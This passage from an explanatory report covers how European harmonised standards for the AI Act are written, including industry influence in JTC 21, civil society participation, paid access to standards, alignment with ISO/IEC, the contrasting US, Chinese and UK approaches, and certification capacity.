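The Commission also said it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. The Commission objected to the expert-group rules, arguing that a ban on conflicts of interest would keep out the companies that make AI and deprive the committee of their knowledge.

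This is a good objection to a ban but a weak one to disclosure, because JTC 21 could keep a Microsoft engineer and still publish who employs them. The Commission also argues that publishing more could harm the standards bodies commercially, which is more plausible for draft texts than for a list of employers.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make their procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. Two days later, her office announced the outcome as a request for more transparency.

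The Ombudsman's suggestions aren't binding, and the Commission doesn't run CEN or CENELEC. But it does set conditions when it requests standards. The current request requires a report every six months that covers how the two bodies involve small firms and civil society. The next request could try to require affiliations as well.

### Why industry is there, and who else has a seat

Standards bodies argue that the people who will use a standard should agree on it. Under their rules, consensus doesn't have to be unanimous, but no important group should still oppose the text on a substantial point. Companies that have accepted a text are more likely to follow it, and their engineers can spot requirements that nobody could meet. For example, a lawyer might want the CV software to log the reason for every score, but an engineer would know that a neural network doesn't produce one. The Commission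 makes a similar argument, calling the industry majority a "functional feature" of highly technical standards.

The process can also stop a text that too few countries support. ETUC reports in its newsletter that the draft of EN 18286 failed at public enquiry because it won too few national members and too few votes weighted by population. The enquiry produced 1,288 comments, and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March 2026 to deal with requests to reconsider its answers to them. The revised standard passed that summer. ETUC doesn't say who opposed the first version, so the episode doesn't show whether civil society or industry had more influence.

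EU law gives four organisations the right to take part in setting standards, but without a vote. They represent small firms (SBS), consumers (ANEC), environmental groups (ECOS) and trade unions (ETUC). Together they receive an average of about 4.2 million euros a year from the EU, of which ETUC gets 366,000. That money has to cover their work on all standards, from machinery to AI.

ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group. SBS leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC and SBS founded a group on inclusiveness, which ETUC chairs. In April 2025, ETUC announced that an ANEC representative had become co-chair. ETUC also has its own task force, which met in June to prepare joint comments on two of the drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*.

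Participation is harder in the national standards bodies, which hold the votes. In the European Commission's *Workstream 3 NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight of 14 respondents had no contact person for small firms, civil society or academia. Belgian environmental, social and consumer groups asked their government to remove the national body's membership fee, according to ETUC's *STAND Newsletter* (2024). One non-profit's expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to documents took nine months. Anyone in a member country can comment during a public enquiry without joining, as ETUC points out, but by then the working group has settled the structure and most of the text.

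### Should engineers' committees decide about rights?

Harmonised standards used to deal mainly with health and safety. A toy standard, for example, can limit how much of a chemical a toy releases when a child chews it, and a laboratory can measure that. The AI Act is the first law to use such standards to show that products respect fundamental rights, as the researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell have observed.

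The strongest argument against this is that a right protects people even when protecting them is expensive or unpopular, so those who bear the cost shouldn't decide how far the protection goes. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on a right to be provided for by law. Voters can't remove a member of JTC 21 the way they can remove a legislator who tolerates too much discrimination in hiring, and they usually can't find out who the members are.

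*Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a conference paper, accepts that democracies can delegate decisions to experts, as they do with central banks. It objects to bodies with strong corporate influence, little public oversight and high costs of entry. JTC 21 has no equivalent of central bank governors, who are public figures and answer questions in parliament.

Defenders can reply that, without a standard, each supplier would probably decide alone what the Act's broad words require. Parliaments won't debate details such as how many applications a tester should sample. A committee at least writes down its answer and lets unions and equality bodies object. The public can then comment, the Commission can refuse the text, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object. A rejected applicant can still sue for discrimination, because following a standard doesn't exempt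 anyone from discrimination law.

This reply works well for methods of measurement, because a committee can decide how to draw a sample and what a test report must contain without deciding how much unequal treatment society should accept. It works less well for the choice of measure, since the same hiring tool can pass a test based on error rates and fail one based on selection rates. Whoever chooses the measure therefore makes part of the political decision, even if the law later sets the threshold.

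A standard's scope can have the same effect. The draft on bias, prEN 18283, covers bias that the provider or deployer did not intend. Suppose the CV company deliberately ranks people with career gaps lower, which puts many mothers at a disadvantage. The company could argue that the draft doesn't cover this difference because the company intended it and wrote it into the specification. The rule might still be unlawful indirect discrimination, but people testing the software against the standard might never examine it.

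Even a well-chosen measure may not produce a fair result. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every required step to reduce bias "and then the harm may still be there". Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, agreed that the usual focus on process makes results harder to enforce. Legislators could partly address this by setting limits for the uses where wrong decisions do the most harm and leaving the methods to committees.

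### Paying to read the rules

People usually have to buy a standard to check what the committee decided. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged this practice after the Commission refused them access to four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in their favour. It found an overriding public interest in letting people read harmonised standards, because they have legal effects and form part of EU law.

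The ruling gives people access to a standard on request, but it didn't settle whether standards can be copyrighted, and it doesn't clearly apply to drafts. The European Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, and that it must refuse access to drafts and minutes to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman pointed out in a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

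By the Commission's reasoning, the ruling has covered EN 18286 since the standard was cited in October 2026. A trade union can therefore ask the Commission for a copy. It has no such right to the draft standard on accuracy, although it could still influence that text.

The standards bodies have reason to worry about their income. ISO and IEC sued the Commission in the EU's General Court in late 2024 over its release of harmonised standards based on their texts. In CEN-CENELEC's *Survey on Business Model Innovation and Digital Maturity*, launched in April 2025, the national members said they rely widely on sales of individual standards and public funding, and recognised that this model has a limited future.

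If standards become free, the committees that write them will need other funding. National bodies could raise their membership fees, but that would make it harder for consumer groups and small firms to join. Public money would avoid this and seems fair for standards that support a law. In a consultation on revising the standardisation regulation, the European Commission listed both access to standards and balanced participation among the main problems, so solving them together would make sense.

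### How Europe adopts international texts

Europe can adopt some international standards instead of writing its own. ISO and CEN signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991 to avoid duplicating work, and IEC and CENELEC have a similar arrangement, now called the Frankfurt Agreement. CEN can adopt a finished ISO standard, or the two organisations can develop one together, with one leading the drafting and the members of both commenting and voting in parallel.

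European standards bodies often adopt international standards. At the end of 2023, 35 per cent of CEN's standards were direct adoptions from ISO and 81 per cent of CENELEC's came from IEC, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation. But the two bodies' agreements with ISO and IEC give priority to international work only if it meets European legal and market needs. JTC 21's official scope, as reproduced in iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, requires the committee to consider adopting texts from SC 42 and to support EU law and values.

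For AI, these aims often conflict, which is why Europe adopted ISO/IEC 42001 but wrote its own standard, EN 18286, for the AI Act. International standards also contain few of the firm requirements the Act needs. An expert who worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had lobbied to keep it that way because "requirements cost industry a lot of money".

The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work on the European quality standard by more than a year, according to the same investigation. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international text became the editor of the European one. Experts eventually agreed to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line, keep what fitted and change the rest.

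International and European standards bodies still work together where their needs are more alike. ISO and IEC led the development of ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, while Europe ran a parallel procedure. ETUC expected the standard, if the Commission approves it, to support at least part of the Act's record-keeping duty. Engineers in different countries can agree on how to record a time or a software version without settling what a company owes to job applicants.

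### The American, Chinese and British routes

Outside the EU, governments use AI standards in quite different ways.

| | Who writes the main documents | What gives them force | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | JTC 21, at the Commission's request | The AI Act, through the Official Journal | Mostly the provider |
| US | NIST and private standards bodies | Contracts and some state laws | Mostly the company |
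| China | Committees under government direction | Mandatory standards and regulators' reviews | The standard, for some tests of generative AI |
| UK | BSI, with government guidance alongside | Contracts and existing regulators | The company and its customers |

In the US, private organisations write most standards, and federal law requires government agencies to use them where practical. In 2025 NIST began writing early texts called "zero drafts". It develops them with public comments, then offers them to a private standards body, which can change them as it likes. The first zero drafts were about documenting models and datasets and testing AI systems.

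A zero draft could save a committee months and could also change who has influence. Shrishak describes European working groups that start without a draft and ask for contributions, which favours companies that already have an internal policy to offer. If a public agency supplies the first text, every company has to argue for changes to it.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards and open protocols and to study agents' security and identity. A bank, for instance, needs to know which customer an agent acts for and what that customer has allowed it to do. These standards will be voluntary, but states can give such documents legal weight. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 lets a company defend itself by showing that it substantially complied with NIST's risk framework for generative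 AI or a similar one.

China has mandatory national standards, marked GB, and recommended ones, marked GB/T. GB 45438-2025, mandatory since September 2025, specifies how companies must label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's data. A recommended standard on the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in November. Its forerunner, a 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, sets numerical thresholds of the kind that European drafters avoid. Testers ask at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

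These figures make the result easy to check, but another country can't simply adopt them, because the 2024 document's list of unacceptable content begins with violations of "core socialist values". A French laboratory could confirm that a chatbot scored 93 per cent on the test, but the result would be of little use to a French regulator.

The UK has no general AI law. It relies on existing regulators and on a market of firms that assess AI. Its 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance aims to develop that market, and the government promised an £11 million innovation fund and a group of experts to work on a code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors. BSI is still a member of CEN, so it has to adopt European standards such as EN 18286. A British company can therefore follow the same standards as a German one, but it gains a presumption of conformity only for systems it sells in the EU.

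### An accepted certifier and an accepted standard

Countries with different rules can still trust one another's certifiers because their accreditation bodies examine each other. Assessors from several countries visit an accreditation body, check whether it follows ISO/IEC 17011 and watch its staff at work. If it passes, the other participating bodies treat its accreditations as equivalent to their own. They repeat the examination periodically.

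Suppose an American certifier accredited by ANAB certifies the CV company against ISO/IEC 42001. A Dutch employer can rely on the certifier's competence as much as if the Dutch accreditation body had accredited it, so the company doesn't need a second ISO/IEC 42001 audit. But the certificate doesn't show a Dutch authority how the company meets Article 17 of the AI Act, because the certifier checked a different set of requirements.

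Recognition between accreditation bodies also doesn't oblige a government to accept their work. UKAS accreditation stopped counting for EU notified bodies after the UK left the single market, although UKAS was no less competent than before. Some buyers may also prefer an accreditation body they know, as BSI's three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 suggest.

Governments can go further by signing mutual recognition agreements. The EU and the US have had one since 1998 for products such as telecommunications equipment. It lets a designated American laboratory test equipment for the European market against European requirements. The AI Act similarly lets an assessor from outside the EU act as a notified body if the EU has an agreement with its country and the assessor meets equivalent conditions. The CV company might then use an assessor closer to home, though its product would still have to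 meet the Act.

Before a government accepts another country's standard in place of its own, it has to compare the two standards' requirements. For EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001, it could accept the clauses that match, such as those on internal audits, but not those on risk, because "risk" has a different meaning in each standard.

### Are there enough assessors?

Recognition is of little use if companies can't find anyone to assess their systems. In 2024 the British government counted 524 firms in the UK that supplied AI assurance, 84 of which specialised in it. The count doesn't show how many of their employees are competent to assess an AI system, because the UK has no agreed qualification for this work. Singapore does check competence, and had accredited five testing firms by October 2026, when its programme had only just begun.

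The law can create demand for certification faster than assessors can meet it, as happened with medical devices in the EU. After the EU tightened its rules, every notified body had to apply for a new designation. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new regulation, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The EU extended the deadlines the following year, in some cases to 2028, partly to prevent device shortages.

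Most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves under the AI Act, so demand for outside assessment will come mainly from biometric systems and from products that already require it. Many of those products are medical devices, so notified bodies that have only recently worked through one backlog will also have to judge training data and human oversight. To hire people who understand machine learning, they will have to compete with AI companies that can usually pay more.

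Assessors also need settled standards to learn. Courses can already teach EN 18286, but the European requirements for accuracy and human oversight are still in draft. Notified bodies could start practising on real systems with the drafts, as long as they are prepared to retrain their staff when the texts change.
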